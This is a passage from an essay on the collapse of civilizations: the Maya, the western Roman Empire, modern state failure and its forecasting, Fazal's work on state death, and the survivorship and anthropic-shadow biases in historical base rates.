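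Uxmal and Chichén Itzá went through the same dry decades with different results. Uxmal lies in the Puuc hills, which have fertile soil but no permanent surface water, and people there relied on reservoirs and cisterns. The inscriptions at Uxmal date only from 895 to 907, a period with two multiyear droughts, and archaeologists place the end of its political system around 950, about eight years after the 13-year drought. The older part of Chichén Itzá also declined during the droughts, but a newer part recovered. James and colleagues suggest that the city could draw on tribute from a wide area and perhaps on trade with central Mexico. It later declined between about 1025 and 1050, when other records from the region show an even longer drought.

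There were eight multiyear droughts in 150 years, or one every 19 years on average, so many political events would fall within a decade of a drought by chance. The authors also acknowledge that the dates of the buildings and the end of occupation are less certain than those of the droughts. The contrast between the two cities is more informative than the match in dates. It suggests that the damage from a drought depended on how a city was governed and where else it could get food.

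The stalagmite is less useful for studying the southern cities, because the cave is in the far north and the record begins in 871, after the kings of Palenque, Copán and Tikal had put up their last dated monuments. War had done serious damage in parts of the south by then. A neighbouring kingdom defeated Dos Pilas, in Guatemala, in 761, and the people who remained tore stone from its palaces and temples to build defensive walls. At nearby Aguateca, attackers burned the houses of the elite early in the ninth century, and the residents fled so quickly that they left their belongings on the floors.

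War and drought could both have weakened kings' standing. Maya rulers claimed to deal with the gods on their people's behalf, which included securing good harvests. James and colleagues add that an unpredictable rainy season may have undermined confidence in rulers as much as a dry one, since farmers have to decide when to plant. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Kings commissioned the inscriptions, so no surviving text records what their subjects thought of them, but archaeologists can see that most southern cities stopped putting up royal monuments and never started again.

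Maya society outlived these kingdoms. Mayapán became the leading city of Yucatán in the following centuries, and scribes kept writing hieroglyphic books on bark paper until after the Spanish conquest. The last independent Maya kingdom, in northern Guatemala, fell in 1697, and several million people speak Mayan languages today. But the old southern heartland remained thinly populated for centuries.

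### The western Roman Empire

In 400, the western Roman emperor governed Britain, Gaul, Spain, Italy and much of North Africa. Vandals and other groups crossed the Rhine in 406, Roman rule in Britain ended soon afterwards, and Goths sacked Rome in 410. In 439 the Vandals captured Carthage and with it some of the western government's richest sources of tax revenue. Each lost province left less money for the army that had to defend the rest. In 476 the general Odoacer deposed the last emperor in Italy.

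The political break-up took about seventy years and did not spread to the eastern half of the empire. The emperors in Constantinople kept their wealthiest provinces, and in the sixth century they reconquered Italy and the Vandal kingdom.

Historians disagree about what the break-up meant for everyone else. The archaeologist Bryan Ward-Perkins outlines the dispute in *The End of The Roman Empire*. An older view held that violent invasion destroyed Roman civilization. Many recent scholars have argued that the empire peacefully took in the newcomers as its defenders, and that Roman culture gradually turned into something else. Ward-Perkins thinks this is far too gentle, and complains that some of the new work "reads like an account of a tea party at the Roman vicarage" (quoted in World Archaeology's *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization*).

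Ward-Perkins's own argument starts from pottery, which is a good guide to what ordinary people could buy. Broken pots survive in the ground, their clay and shape show where and when they were made, and poor households used them as well as rich ones. *The Fall of Rome* (Oxford University Press, 2005), an excerpt from his book, describes a peasant in northern Italy who might eat from dishes made near Naples, store liquids in a North African jar and sleep under a tiled roof. Ward-Perkins estimates that western Europeans did not produce and distribute goods at this level again until perhaps the fourteenth century.

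Britain lost the most. In *A Return to Prehistory?* (2005), Ward-Perkins reports that the potter's wheel disappeared there early in the fifth century and did not return for almost 300 years. Building in mortared stone or brick also stopped. He concedes that mortared building could have gone out of fashion along with other Roman ways of showing status. The loss of the wheel is better evidence of economic decline, because the wheel is just a faster way to make thin-walled pots, and people would have had no cultural reason to give it up. He infers that too few customers remained to support a specialist potter, though he admits that this is hard to believe.

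Luxury goods continued to circulate. An East Anglian ruler was buried at Sutton Hoo in the early seventh century with silver from the eastern Mediterranean and superb local jewellery. The treasure also included a wheel-made pottery bottle that was almost certainly imported, but a Roman peasant could have owned a better one.

Ward-Perkins also compares Britain after Roman rule with Britain before it. Before the conquest of 43 CE, people in the south imported wine and pottery from Gaul, struck silver coins and sold pots across whole regions. In the fifth and sixth centuries they did none of this reliably, and southern Britain did not return to its pre-Roman level until around 700. *Britain after Rome*, a London Review of Books review of a book by the historian Robin Fleming, describes how the loss affected daily life. Nails disappeared from boots and coffins, and people at Cadbury in Somerset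 dug up cremation urns from 200-year-old cemeteries and cooked in them.

In the Mediterranean the decline was slower and less complete. North African potters kept exporting tableware until the second half of the seventh century, but to fewer and fewer places, and by the sixth century only the elite were using it. In northern Italy, the range of Roman kitchenware shrank to a few basic shapes, mainly a simple round cooking pot. Ward-Perkins says he knows of no area of the post-Roman West where the range of pottery matched that of Roman times. He admits the fall in total quantity is very hard to prove, although it is obvious to anyone who has excavated sites from both periods.

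The population also fell, to perhaps half or a quarter of the Roman level, according to Times Higher Education's *The end of the world as they knew it*, a review of Ward-Perkins's book. These figures are rough, since nobody took a census that could be used to check them.

In *The Environmental Fall of the Roman Empire* (2016), the historian Kyle Harper points out that skeletons show Romans were shorter than both the Iron Age people before them and the early medieval people after them. He attributes this mainly to infectious disease, which spread easily in a crowded and well-connected empire and stunted children's growth. This is compatible with the evidence from pottery, because people after Rome fell could have had worse dishes, leakier roofs and fewer neighbours and still have grown up healthier.

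### How much did plague and climate matter?

Harper argues that nature did much to bring down the Roman Empire. In his Smithsonian magazine article, *How Climate Change and Plague Helped Bring Down the Roman Empire*, he writes that the empire grew during a long spell of warm, wet and stable weather, which then ended. Three pandemics followed: the Antonine plague in the second century, the plague of Cyprian in the third, and bubonic plague under the emperor Justinian in the sixth. Harper writes that the last of these killed "maybe half the population". Volcanic eruptions in the 530s and 540s also brought on at least 150 years of colder weather.

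Justinian's plague began in 541, and the volcanic cooling a few years earlier. By then the West had been without an emperor for two generations, so neither can explain the western empire's fall. According to BMCR's *The Fate of Rome* (2019), a review by one of Harper's critics, even Harper's own book presents climate and disease only as indirect factors in the West's end. Harper describes the Huns, for example, as climate refugees whose arrival set other peoples moving, although the reviewer doubts that the Huns were anywhere near the drought. Disease may even have helped Rome once. Harper's *The Fate of Rome* suggests that sickness, perhaps malaria, helped to drive back Attila's Huns when they invaded Italy in 452.

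The dispute over plague is therefore mostly about how many people died and the later fate of the eastern empire. The BMCR reviewer reports estimates of deaths from the Antonine plague ranging from 1 to 25 percent of the empire's population. *Comparative SIR/SEIR modeling of the Antonine Plague in Rome* simulated several possible diseases in the city of Rome and found an increase in mortality of no more than about 7 percent. But none of its simulations reproduced the 2,000 deaths a day reported in the ancient sources, so the model may be missing something or the sources may be unreliable.

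*Modeling the Justinianic Plague* describes a dispute over how many people Justinian's plague killed. "Maximalists" believe it killed between a quarter and a half of the eastern empire's people within a few years, while their opponents think such figures are greatly exaggerated.

Mordechai, Eisenberg and colleagues (2019), in *The Justinianic Plague*, made the sceptical case by looking for traces of mass death in eight kinds of evidence: written sources, laws, coins, papyri, inscriptions, pollen, ancient DNA and burials. If half the population had died, farmland should have gone back to scrub and people should have left fewer inscriptions and papyri. Mordechai and colleagues found no clear break they could tie to the plague, and much that continued through it. *Rejecting Catastrophe* (2019) similarly concludes that plague may have killed many people in particular places, but that its direct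 effects in the longer run were "minor at most".

The Cambridge historian Peter Sarris disagrees. Gavi's *How to gauge a plague* reports his argument that genetic research has strengthened the case for a serious pandemic. Several people buried in a sixth-century cemetery at Edix Hill, in Cambridgeshire, died with bubonic plague. If the disease reached a rural community at the far end of Europe, it probably reached many others that no chronicler described. But DNA from a skeleton can confirm only that a person had plague, not what share of the neighbours died. Mordechai and Eisenberg cite the historian Kristina Sessa, who makes this point about genetic evidence in general.

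The sceptics have weakened the highest estimates of plague deaths, but they have done less to show that the plague was harmless. A loss of half the population would be hard to miss in so many kinds of evidence, while a loss of a tenth might well go unnoticed in all of them. Haldon, Elton and colleagues (2018) also object, in *Plagues, climate change, and the end of an empire*, that people's decisions are mostly absent from Harper's story. The eastern and western empires faced the same second- and third-century epidemics, but only the western empire fell in the fifth century. Any explanation of its fall has to include differences between the two, such as the West's long exposed frontiers, its civil wars and the loss of Africa's revenue.

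### Is "collapse" the right word?

Some archaeologists object to calling events like these collapses. In *Questioning Collapse* (2009), which they edited in reply to popular books such as Jared Diamond's *Collapse*, Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee argue that societies rarely vanish. People move, reorganize and carry on under different rulers, and their descendants are often still there. The wording matters for the Maya because stories of a lost civilization leave out the millions of Maya alive today. Guy Middleton, whose *Understanding Collapse* (2017) covers all three cases, likewise holds that collapse usually ends a state or a ruling ideology, while most of the population and much of its culture continue.

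Researchers who study the damage closely often agree that total collapse is rare. Even in a paper with "collapse" in its title, Manning and colleagues write that history contains few cases of "real total collapse" and that many underlying parts of life usually continue. Collapses can also look more complete than they were, because kings and officials produced most of the writing and the largest buildings. When they disappear, the whole society can seem to have disappeared too.

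The objection that these societies were transformed rather than destroyed works well against the idea that everyone died or that a culture ended, but less well against the claim that life became much poorer or that far fewer people were alive a century or two later. Ward-Perkins's evidence from Roman kitchen pottery and roof tiles shows a decline that reached peasants. The southern Maya lowlands lost most of their people as well as their kings.

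Middleton's view that most people lived through a collapse is compatible with Ward-Perkins's view that it was a collapse, because a large decline can be gradual. A population that halves over a century shrinks by about 0.7 percent a year. A region of 100,000 people would lose around 700 in the first year, through a mix of extra deaths, fewer births and departures. Most families could live through that without any one year standing out as a disaster, yet after a century half the villages might be empty. A single famine that killed half the population would produce the same total decline, and the two can look much alike in the archaeological record unless archaeologists can date the abandonment of houses to within a few years.

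### What the three cases have in common

In all three collapses, the institutions that depended on resources from a wide area failed, while people who grew their own food had the best chance of carrying on. The Mycenaean palaces needed imported metal, the Maya kings needed labour and tribute, and the western emperors needed taxes from distant provinces. Some neighbours, such as Egypt, Chichén Itzá and Constantinople, survived even though they were connected to the places that fell and faced some of the same pressures.

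None of the single-cause explanations has held up well against better evidence. The Hittites had survived an earlier run of extreme dry years, northern Maya cities grew in the driest part of the region, and Justinian's plague came too late to bring down the Western Roman Empire. The case histories are consistent with the common idea that a shock destroys a society only when it is already weak, but they don't prove it. To test it, researchers would need a measure of how weak each society was before the shock, and a record of similar shocks that did no lasting harm. The Gordion tree rings are a small record of this kind, but there is nothing as clear for the Maya and Roman cases.

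The three collapses differed in cause, speed and aftermath. Drought is a serious candidate as a cause in Anatolia and Yucatán, but in the Roman West it matters only if a disputed theory about the Huns is right. The eastern Mediterranean palaces fell within about fifty years, while Maya kingdoms failed one by one over more than two centuries. Greeks lost writing, whereas Maya scribes and Italian clergy went on using it. Southern Britain took about three hundred years to regain its pre-Roman level of economic complexity, and the southern Maya cities never recovered. Estimates of how fast a collapse happens and how long recovery takes therefore depend on the case and on whether one looks at governments, goods or people.

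The simplest models of state lifespans treat each state's ending as independent of the others. The Hittite and Mycenaean states of the Bronze Age ended within decades of each other, probably for connected reasons, so counting them as separate cases overstates the amount of evidence. The falls of the Maya kingdoms may also have been connected, through war and migration.

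## What do modern state failures add?

Researchers can usually date the failure of a state after the Second World War to the month. They often have statistics on the country from earlier years, and they have statistics on other countries that did not fail. Archaeologists, by comparison, rarely know how a Bronze Age kingdom was faring ten years before its palace burned. The modern states also had electricity, modern medicine and industrial weapons, so they resemble today's societies more closely than Hattusa or Tikal did. But the modern record covers only a few decades, and most of the events in it were much milder than a collapse.

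### Predicting political instability

The best-known statistical model of modern state failure comes from the Political Instability Task Force, a research group that the US Central Intelligence Agency funds. Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), studied every country with more than 500,000 people between 1955 and 2003. They looked for three kinds of event:

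- A civil war, with at least 1,000 deaths in total and 100 a year.
- An "adverse regime change", such as a sharp move from democracy towards autocracy, a radical revolution, the contested break-up of a federation, or the collapse of central authority.
- A campaign by the state to destroy an ethnic or political group.

The team counted events in the same country less than five years apart as one episode. It found 141 episodes in about 7,500 country-years (one country observed for one year), so an episode began in 1.9 percent of them.

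That is four to six times the yearly risk of ending that researchers have calculated for premodern empires. But the two rates measure different things, because the list includes countries that did not come close to collapse. France is listed for June 1958, when the Fourth Republic handed power to Charles de Gaulle, and the United Kingdom is listed for 1971 to 1982 because of the conflict in Northern Ireland.

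Some scholars think "state failure" is too loose a category to be useful. *States under Stress* (Cambridge University Press, 2026), the introduction to a volume on Lebanon, Syria and Iraq, points out that writers have applied the term to cases as different as Somalia in the early 1990s and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. The volume focuses instead on what survived in the three countries as their rulers lost control.

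New episodes are rare, so Goldstone and colleagues borrowed the case-control method that medical researchers use for uncommon diseases. They matched each country where instability began with three randomly chosen countries in the same region that had stayed stable. If an African country became unstable in 1969, for example, they picked three African countries that were free of instability from 1965 to 1971, and compared conditions in all four in 1967. They had reliable earlier data for 117 episodes, which they matched with 351 stable cases. They drew the stable cases three times to check that the results did not depend on which ones were picked.

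Four variables were enough to separate most of the unstable countries from the stable ones:

- the type of regime
- infant mortality relative to the world average
- whether at least four neighbouring countries had major internal conflicts
- whether the government discriminated against a minority

Regime type mattered most. The most dangerous type was a partial democracy with factionalism, where leaders face competitive elections but rival blocs treat politics as winner-take-all. Venezuela in the early 2000s is one of the paper's examples. The odds of instability in factional partial democracies were about 37 times those in full autocracies, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 14 to 101. Full democracies were not significantly less stable than full autocracies.

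Inequality, inflation, ethnic diversity and dependence on oil exports added nothing significant once the model included these four variables. That doesn't rule out theories that blame collapse on growing inequality, because the model forecasts trouble two years ahead, and a condition that builds up over generations can matter a great deal without helping to predict the year a state fails. The importance of factionalism fits the idea that states become vulnerable when their elites are divided.

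### What 80 percent accuracy means

With data from two years earlier, the model correctly identified just over 80 percent of the countries where instability began and a similar share of those that stayed stable. With data from four years earlier, its accuracy was about 75 percent.

These figures come from a sample in which a quarter of the countries were about to become unstable. In the real world the share is below 2 percent, so false alarms are much more common. In a more realistic test, Goldstone and colleagues ranked all eligible countries by risk in each year from 1995 to 2004, using coefficients estimated only from earlier data. Instability began 21 times in 1,246 country-years, and in 18 of those cases the model had placed the country in the top fifth for risk.

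However, that top fifth contained 251 country-years, and the country stayed stable in 233 of them. A country in the group had about a 7 percent chance of becoming unstable in the forecast year, compared with 0.3 percent for the rest. The forecasts showed real skill, since they identified a small group of countries where most of the danger was concentrated. But even for those countries, the best forecast for any single year was stability. Accuracy alone is a poor measure here, because predicting stability everywhere would have been right 98 percent of the time.

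The test was also easier than it looks. The team estimated the coefficients from earlier data, but had chosen the four variables using the whole period up to 2003. *The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) found that the model's predictive power peaked in 1995–2004, the same decade as the test, and was relatively poor afterwards. The Arab uprisings, which began in late 2010 and affected several autocracies for which the model had predicted little risk, explain only part of the decline. The paper concludes that the drivers of instability change over time. If they can change within twenty years, a forecaster needs a good reason to assume that the causes of ancient state collapses still apply.

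Newer models use more data and different methods. Margalef (2026) uses machine learning to estimate the probability of state failure in 160 countries, defining failure as a government's inability to perform its core functions. *New Approaches to Forecasting Civil Violence and Geopolitical Crises* (Soltani, Springman and Wibbels, 2025) explains why the start of a crisis is still hard to forecast. New crises are rare, they are harder to predict than the continuation of existing ones, and most statistics are published too seldom to capture fast political change. The paper adds monthly data on civic activity to address the last problem.

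*Repair, Capacity, and Collapse* (2026) starts from a theory that compares a state's capacity for repair with the accumulated violations of legitimacy, security and welfare. In data on 52 country cases from 2005 to 2025, the ratio of the two separated high-risk from low-risk cases about as well as the leading fragility indices do, so the theory has not yet clearly improved accuracy.

Imperfect rankings can still be useful to anyone who deals with many countries. *Breaking point* (2025), for example, presents a model of vulnerable regimes to help customers of EIFO, Denmark's export and investment fund, manage country risk. A lender with loans in 50 countries can charge more in the riskiest ten and come out ahead, even if most of those ten stay stable. Someone estimating the risk of a global catastrophe can't use rankings this way, because there is only one world.

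### The near disappearance of state death

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal studies a different kind of ending, state death, which she defines as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. Fazal (2022), in *The Return of Conquest?*, reports that between 1816 and 1945 a state disappeared every three years on average, and that about a quarter of all states died violently at some point. The world had roughly 65 states then, about a third as many as now, so the risk for each was about 0.5 percent a year, which is close to the estimates for premodern empires.

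Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, found that violent state death "virtually ceases" after 1945. A forecaster in 1945 could have used 130 years of fairly good records to calculate that a world with 190 states would lose about one a year, but there have been only a few cases since. North Vietnam took over South Vietnam in 1975, and Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990 and held it until a US-led coalition drove it out. Fazal also counts the US occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq, although they left the borders in place.

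The old rate had depended heavily on relations between states. Fazal found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were much more likely to die than others, and that a state's own power was only weakly related to its survival. Poland, for instance, disappeared for more than a century after Austria, Prussia and Russia divided it up.

Fazal attributes the decline mostly to a norm against conquest, which the United States and its allies wrote into the UN Charter. She adds that nuclear weapons made war between great powers more dangerous, and that trade let countries get resources without seizing them. Schultz (2025) argues in *Holding the World Together?* that the decline should last if it rests on technology and economic development, but is less secure if it rests on norms and American leadership. In *Conquests Are Back*, Fazal (2025) now describes the norm as crumbling.

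In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, Altman (2020) finds that attempts to conquer whole states became rare, but attempts to seize parts of them remained far more common than earlier researchers had recognized. A single norm against taking territory does not easily explain why one kind of conquest declined so much more than the other.

The decline also depends on what counts as death. Lemke (2025), in *How States Die*, counts unrecognized governments that control a populated territory as states, which vastly increases the number of deaths. Lemke also counts Somalia's collapse in 1991 as a death, though it doesn't meet Fazal's definition because no other state took over Somalia's foreign policy. Secure borders may have made failures like Somalia's more likely. Fazal cites the political scientist Boaz Atzili's argument that rulers who did not fear invasion had less need of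 a capable state. In Zaire, Mobutu Sese Seko could focus on enriching himself partly because he didn't need a strong army to defend the borders.

The fall in state deaths shows how quickly a rate based on more than a century of evidence can become outdated. In this case the world became safer, but the earlier record gave no sign of the direction or timing of the change. Advanced AI could change relations between states as much as nuclear weapons did, and we could not tell from past rates whether it would make states more or less secure.

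### Different patterns in different countries

A single average can also hide large differences between countries. Cherif and Barley (2010), in *Cliophysics*, studied how long political regimes lasted in 48 African countries. They fitted a separate curve to each country, allowing the risk of regime change to rise with a regime's age, fall, or do one and then the other.

They found all four patterns. In Zimbabwe the risk rose steadily as a regime aged, while in Tanzania it fell. In eleven countries, including Chad, the risk followed a U-shaped curve, starting high for new regimes, then falling and later rising again. In about half the countries it rose to a peak and then declined.

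This study is about changes of regime, most of which leave the state intact. Its individual curves are also unreliable. Regimes lasted between five and ten years on average, so a country that had been independent for half a century would have had only five to ten, very few for fitting a formula with three parameters. The paper, published in December 2010, described Libya as stable compared with Zimbabwe. Within a year, rebels had overthrown and killed Muammar Gaddafi, while Robert Mugabe ruled Zimbabwe until 2017.

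Even so, the general point matters for anyone who combines many states into one curve. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all states have a constant risk of 2 percent a year and the other half 0.2 percent. The average risk starts at 1.1 percent. After a century most of the riskier states have gone, and the average among the survivors is below 0.5 percent. States therefore appear to grow safer with age, although no individual state's risk has changed. Such mixing can't explain the rising risk that Scheffer and colleagues found among premodern states, because it makes the average risk fall with age. But the average curve may still be a poor guide to any particular state.

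### The Soviet Union and Somalia

The Soviet Union and Somalia both lost their central governments in 1991. The Task Force dates the Soviet episode from August to December of that year. Somalia's began with civil war in 1988 and was still going when the data ended in 2003.

The Soviet break-up itself killed few people, partly because the fifteen republics already had governments, ministries and police. But the Task Force lists separate conflicts in Georgia, Azerbaijan, Moldova and Tajikistan that began between June 1991 and April 1992. The larger loss of life came more slowly. In Russia, male life expectancy fell from about 64 years in 1990 to below 58 in 1994, with heart disease, alcohol, accidents and violence among the main causes. Output fell by roughly 40 percent between 1990 and 1998, according to official figures.

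In Somalia, by contrast, the deaths were rapid and visible. Militias fought over farmland and looted food, and the famine of 1991–92 probably killed more than 200,000 people in a country of several million. Output is hard to compare because no national government was left to measure it. Herders kept exporting livestock, private companies built telephone networks, and relatives abroad sent money home. These sources of income and services help explain the later improvements in living conditions that Kemp describes.

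The two cases differed most in what happened to the weapons. Somali militias took over much of the former army's arsenal, which prolonged the war but posed little danger to distant countries. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, some in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Moscow kept control of the launch systems, and by the end of 1996 the other three countries had sent their warheads to Russia. The United States paid for much of the securing and dismantling of weapons through the Nunn–Lugar programme, which Congress created in 1991. Without that money and a successor government in Moscow, the break-up could have been far more dangerous.

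Outside help did less for Somalia. A US-led force arrived in December 1992 to protect food deliveries, after many people had starved, and the last UN troops left in 1995 without restoring a national government. But Somalis still depended on the outside world for food aid, export markets and wages earned abroad. Russia, too, could sell oil and gas to countries with working economies and borrow from the International Monetary Fund.

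Every failure in the Task Force's data happened within a functioning world economy. Even in the worst decade, only 35 new episodes began worldwide. The matched comparison paired unstable countries with stable ones from the same year, so it could not have detected a cause that raised the risk everywhere at once. Goldstone and colleagues also ran a version of the model without this matching and found that no year differed significantly from the others. The period they studied contains no shock that made states fail all over the world, so it cannot show how a failing country would fare with no working economies left to trade with it or send help.

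## How do survivorship and missing records distort the picture?

The historical record is a biased sample. Short-lived states left few traces, so the states we know about lasted longer on average than states in general, and the yearly risk of a state ending looks too low. Writers on collapse tend to choose societies that collapsed, which makes collapse look like a more likely result of drought or war than it was. An event that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it, so the absence of such events from our past may be weaker evidence of safety than it seems. People often call all three problems "survivorship bias", but they need different corrections, and philosophers still disagree about whether the third needs any.

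### Short-lived states

If half of all states lasted 100 years and the other half lasted 400, the true average would be 250 years. Suppose a researcher picked a date and listed every state that existed then. Long-lived states would be four times as likely to appear on the list, because each exists for four times as many years, so the average lifespan on it would be 340 years. Dividing one by that average gives a yearly risk of 0.29 percent, while the true average gives 0.40 percent.

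Statisticians call this length-biased sampling. The average in such a sample equals the true average plus the variance divided by the true average, so the error grows as lifespans become more varied. If lifespans follow an exponential distribution, the sample average is double the true average.

Real datasets are less distorted than this because researchers look at many dates and can count each state once. But Wand notes that the Seshat databank mostly sampled history every 100 years. A state that lasted a century or more will exist on at least one sampled date. A state that lasted 40 years has only a 40 percent chance of this, and if it is missed, it enters the data only if a researcher deliberately adds it. If states had a constant hazard of ending and a true average lifespan of 200 years, sampling once a century would miss 21 percent of them and raise the average to about 246 years.

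Short-lived states can also be missing from the data for other reasons. A state that fell within a few years of its founding may have left too few artefacts for archaeologists to find. A long-lived state had more time to build things and to appear in its neighbours' writings. Historians may also classify a brief regime as a revolutionary period instead of a state. Wand's example is the republican Commonwealth of England, which lasted eleven years.

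In Wand's alternative to the ageing theory of states, the distribution of recorded lifespans is proportional to:

exp(−λₛt) × (1 − exp(−λₚt))

The first factor is the share of states that last t years at a constant hazard λₛ, and the second is the chance that researchers know about a state that lasted that long. Suppose states last 100 years on average, and a state that lasts 100 years has a 63 percent chance of entering the dataset. Half of all states will then be missing from the dataset, and those included will have an average lifespan of 150 years and a most common lifespan of about 70 years. Young states will therefore look unusually safe, even though the risk doesn't change with age.

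On MOROS, this model scored only 1.1 points worse on the Akaike criterion than the model with rising risk, and the gap was slightly larger on the Seshat data. The researchers who studied ageing in states knew about the problem, and Wand quotes them as saying their selection "does pose a bias against areas with less well documented states". A better test of ageing would use only places and periods with nearly complete records, where few short-lived states could be missing.

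Missing records make the turnover of states look slower than it was. Their effect on the measured rate of collapse is harder to predict, because MOROS also leaves out several famous collapses whose dates are too uncertain.

### States that are still standing

Statisticians call a state that still exists "right-censored", because the right-hand end of its timeline is not yet known. Mishandling these cases makes states look shorter-lived than they are, while missing records have the opposite effect.

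In a hypothetical list of ten states, six have ended, after 150 years on average, and four are still standing at the age of 300. A researcher who ignores the survivors will count six endings in 900 years, a hazard of 0.67 percent a year. One who treats the survivors' present ages as their final lifespans will count ten endings in 2,100 years, or 0.48 percent. Both figures are too high. If the hazard is constant, the best estimate is the number of actual endings divided by all the years observed, including the survivors' years. That gives six endings in 2,100 years, or 0.29 percent.

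The ageing study reduced this problem by stopping at 1800, before most of today's states existed. A forecaster interested in the present can't do that, because every current state is an unfinished case, and so is the world economy. These cases are still informative, since a state that has lasted 300 years is unlikely to have had a hazard of 5 percent a year.

### Societies that survived a crisis

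Suppose a historian studies 20 societies that collapsed and finds that inequality had been growing in 18 of them. This is not strong evidence that inequality causes collapse, because inequality may have been growing just as often in societies that survived. If it had been growing in 90 percent of those too, it would not help to predict which societies would fall. The historian has selected on the outcome, which means choosing cases because they ended in a certain way. Fixing this requires adding societies that survived to the study, not more collapses.

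The Political Instability Task Force avoided this mistake by matching each unstable country with three stable ones. For older societies, the largest such effort is the Seshat project's Crisis Database (CrisisDB). In *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way*, Hoyer, Holder and colleagues (2025) explain that earlier research concentrated on a few well-known cases, such as the fall of the Roman Empire. Their database describes 168 crises, from prehistoric to post-industrial societies. They define a crisis as a period of turmoil and destabilization, whatever its outcome.

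For each crisis, Hoyer and colleagues recorded consequences such as civil war, epidemics and population loss, and any reforms that followed. About half of the crises involved a civil war, but only around one in twenty ended in some form of collapse. The consequences were uncorrelated with one another, so a society that suffered an epidemic was not noticeably more likely to have a civil war. A polity's size, religion, administration and century were also poor predictors of the consequences. They conclude that there was no "typical" crisis.

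This is a useful corrective to books about collapse, in which every crisis ends badly. If the figure of one in twenty is roughly right, someone who saw a premodern society entering a crisis should have expected it to survive, probably with heavy losses. But the figure is the share of crises that ended in collapse. Turning MOROS into a rate of collapse requires the share of state endings that were collapses.

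CrisisDB has selection problems of its own. In the preprint, Hoyer, Holder and colleagues (2024) describe the cases as "suggested by historians". Historians are more likely to remember a period of unrest if it led to something dramatic, which probably makes crises look more dangerous than they were. The researchers also dropped about 80 of their roughly 250 original cases because too little information survived. If severe collapses destroyed more records than mild crises did, those omissions would make crises look less dangerous. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

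*CRISES AVERTED* (Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025), from the same research group, compares the pattern of crises to a ginkgo leaf. The narrow stem represents the fairly consistent pressures that precede a crisis: falling living standards, too many ambitious people competing for too few elite positions, and a government short of money. The broad leaf represents the variety of outcomes. The paper scores each of the 168 crises by how many of 15 possible harmful consequences occurred together. France during the Wars of Religion in the late sixteenth century is near the severe end. A king was among those murdered, more than three million people died from violence, famine or disease, and the ruling dynasty fell.

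The paper's mild cases are four societies that showed early signs of a major crisis but escaped the worst: the early Roman Republic, England in the first half of the nineteenth century, Russia under Tsar Alexander II, and the United States in the Progressive Era, around 1900. The paper attributes each escape to reforms made while unrest was growing, although some governments also relied on repression or on their colonies.

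Four successes cannot show that reform prevents collapse, for the same reason that 20 failures could not show that inequality causes it. Other governments may have tried similar reforms and fallen anyway. The Complexity Science Hub, the Vienna institute where several of the authors work, notes that all four states had expanded their territory in the preceding decades, which gave them extra resources to pay for reform and manage unrest. A society without room to expand might not have been able to do the same. Whether a reform counts as a success also depends on the end date. Russia's reforms look successful if one stops at 1900, but revolution overthrew the monarchy in 1917.

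Choosing cases because they ended in collapse mainly affects arguments about how collapse happens. It leads people to overestimate how often a given pressure ends in collapse, and to mistake conditions that were also common in surviving societies for causes. A base rate can avoid this bias if the list of states was drawn up without regard to how they ended.

### Catastrophes that leave no observers

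An event that killed everyone, such as a large enough asteroid impact, cannot appear in human history, however likely such events are. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this makes the past look safer than it was. They call this bias an observation selection effect, and they call the possible histories that nobody could observe the "anthropic shadow".

Their simplest model has a single possible catastrophe, such as a huge volcanic eruption. It happens with probability P, and if it does, humanity survives with probability Q. Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth, with P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1. On 500 of them there is no eruption, and everyone lives. On the other 500 there is an eruption, and people survive on only 50. This leaves 550 planets with observers, and the observers on 50 of them, or 9 percent, will find an eruption in their past. The general formula, which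 follows from Bayes' theorem, is:

P(eruption in the past, given survivors) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

The true probability was 50 percent, so the survivors' estimate of 9 percent would be too low by a factor of 5.5. As Q, the chance of surviving the event, approaches zero, that factor grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that for events certain to kill everyone, people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

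The bias arises when scientists rely mainly on traces on Earth to estimate the frequency of hazards that could have destroyed humans or their ancestors, such as asteroid impacts. No known crater is both large and recent. This could mean that large impacts are rare, or only that nobody would be here to study the craters if one had happened recently. Astronomers can avoid the bias by counting asteroids in space, since the number they see does not depend on whether one has hit Earth.

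The argument also applies to a well-known defence of particle accelerators. The physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued in 1983 that accelerator collisions were safe because cosmic rays had been producing more energetic ones for billions of years without destroying the Earth or the Moon. Ćirković and colleagues object that humans could only find themselves on a planet that had survived.

### Is survival evidence of safety?

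Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the historical frequency is a fair guide. Thomas reasons that forecasters should go by the evidence they have, even though they could not have had different evidence. Survivors tend to have seen fewer eruptions than the underlying risk would produce, but their long survival is also evidence that deadly events are rare, and these two effects cancel out.

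The mathematics is short. Suppose there have been n periods, each with an unknown probability P of an eruption, and the record shows k eruptions, all of which humanity survived. The probability of that history is:

[n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × Pᵏ × (1 − P)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × Qᵏ

The last factor, Qᵏ, is the chance of surviving all k eruptions. It doesn't contain P, so it multiplies the likelihood of every value of P by the same amount and doesn't affect how they compare. The value of P that best fits the record is the observed frequency, k/n, as it would be for a coin that landed heads k times in n flips.

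An example shows how the two effects cancel. Suppose there were two eruptions in 22 periods, a frequency of one in eleven, and Q is again 0.1. If the true risk were 50 percent per period, survivors would typically find about two eruptions in their past, which is the point Ćirković and colleagues make. Taken alone, the eruption count favours a true risk of 50 percent over one in eleven by about 15 to 1. But humanity would have had only about one chance in 500,000 of lasting 22 periods at a risk of 50 percent, compared with a 15 percent chance at a risk of one in eleven, so survival favours the lower risk by almost 80,000 to 1. Together, the two pieces of evidence still favour the lower risk by about 5,000 to 1.

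On this account, someone who already knows the true risk can use the factor of 5.5 to work out how few eruptions to expect in the survivors' past. A forecaster has to estimate the unknown risk from the known record, which is a different question.

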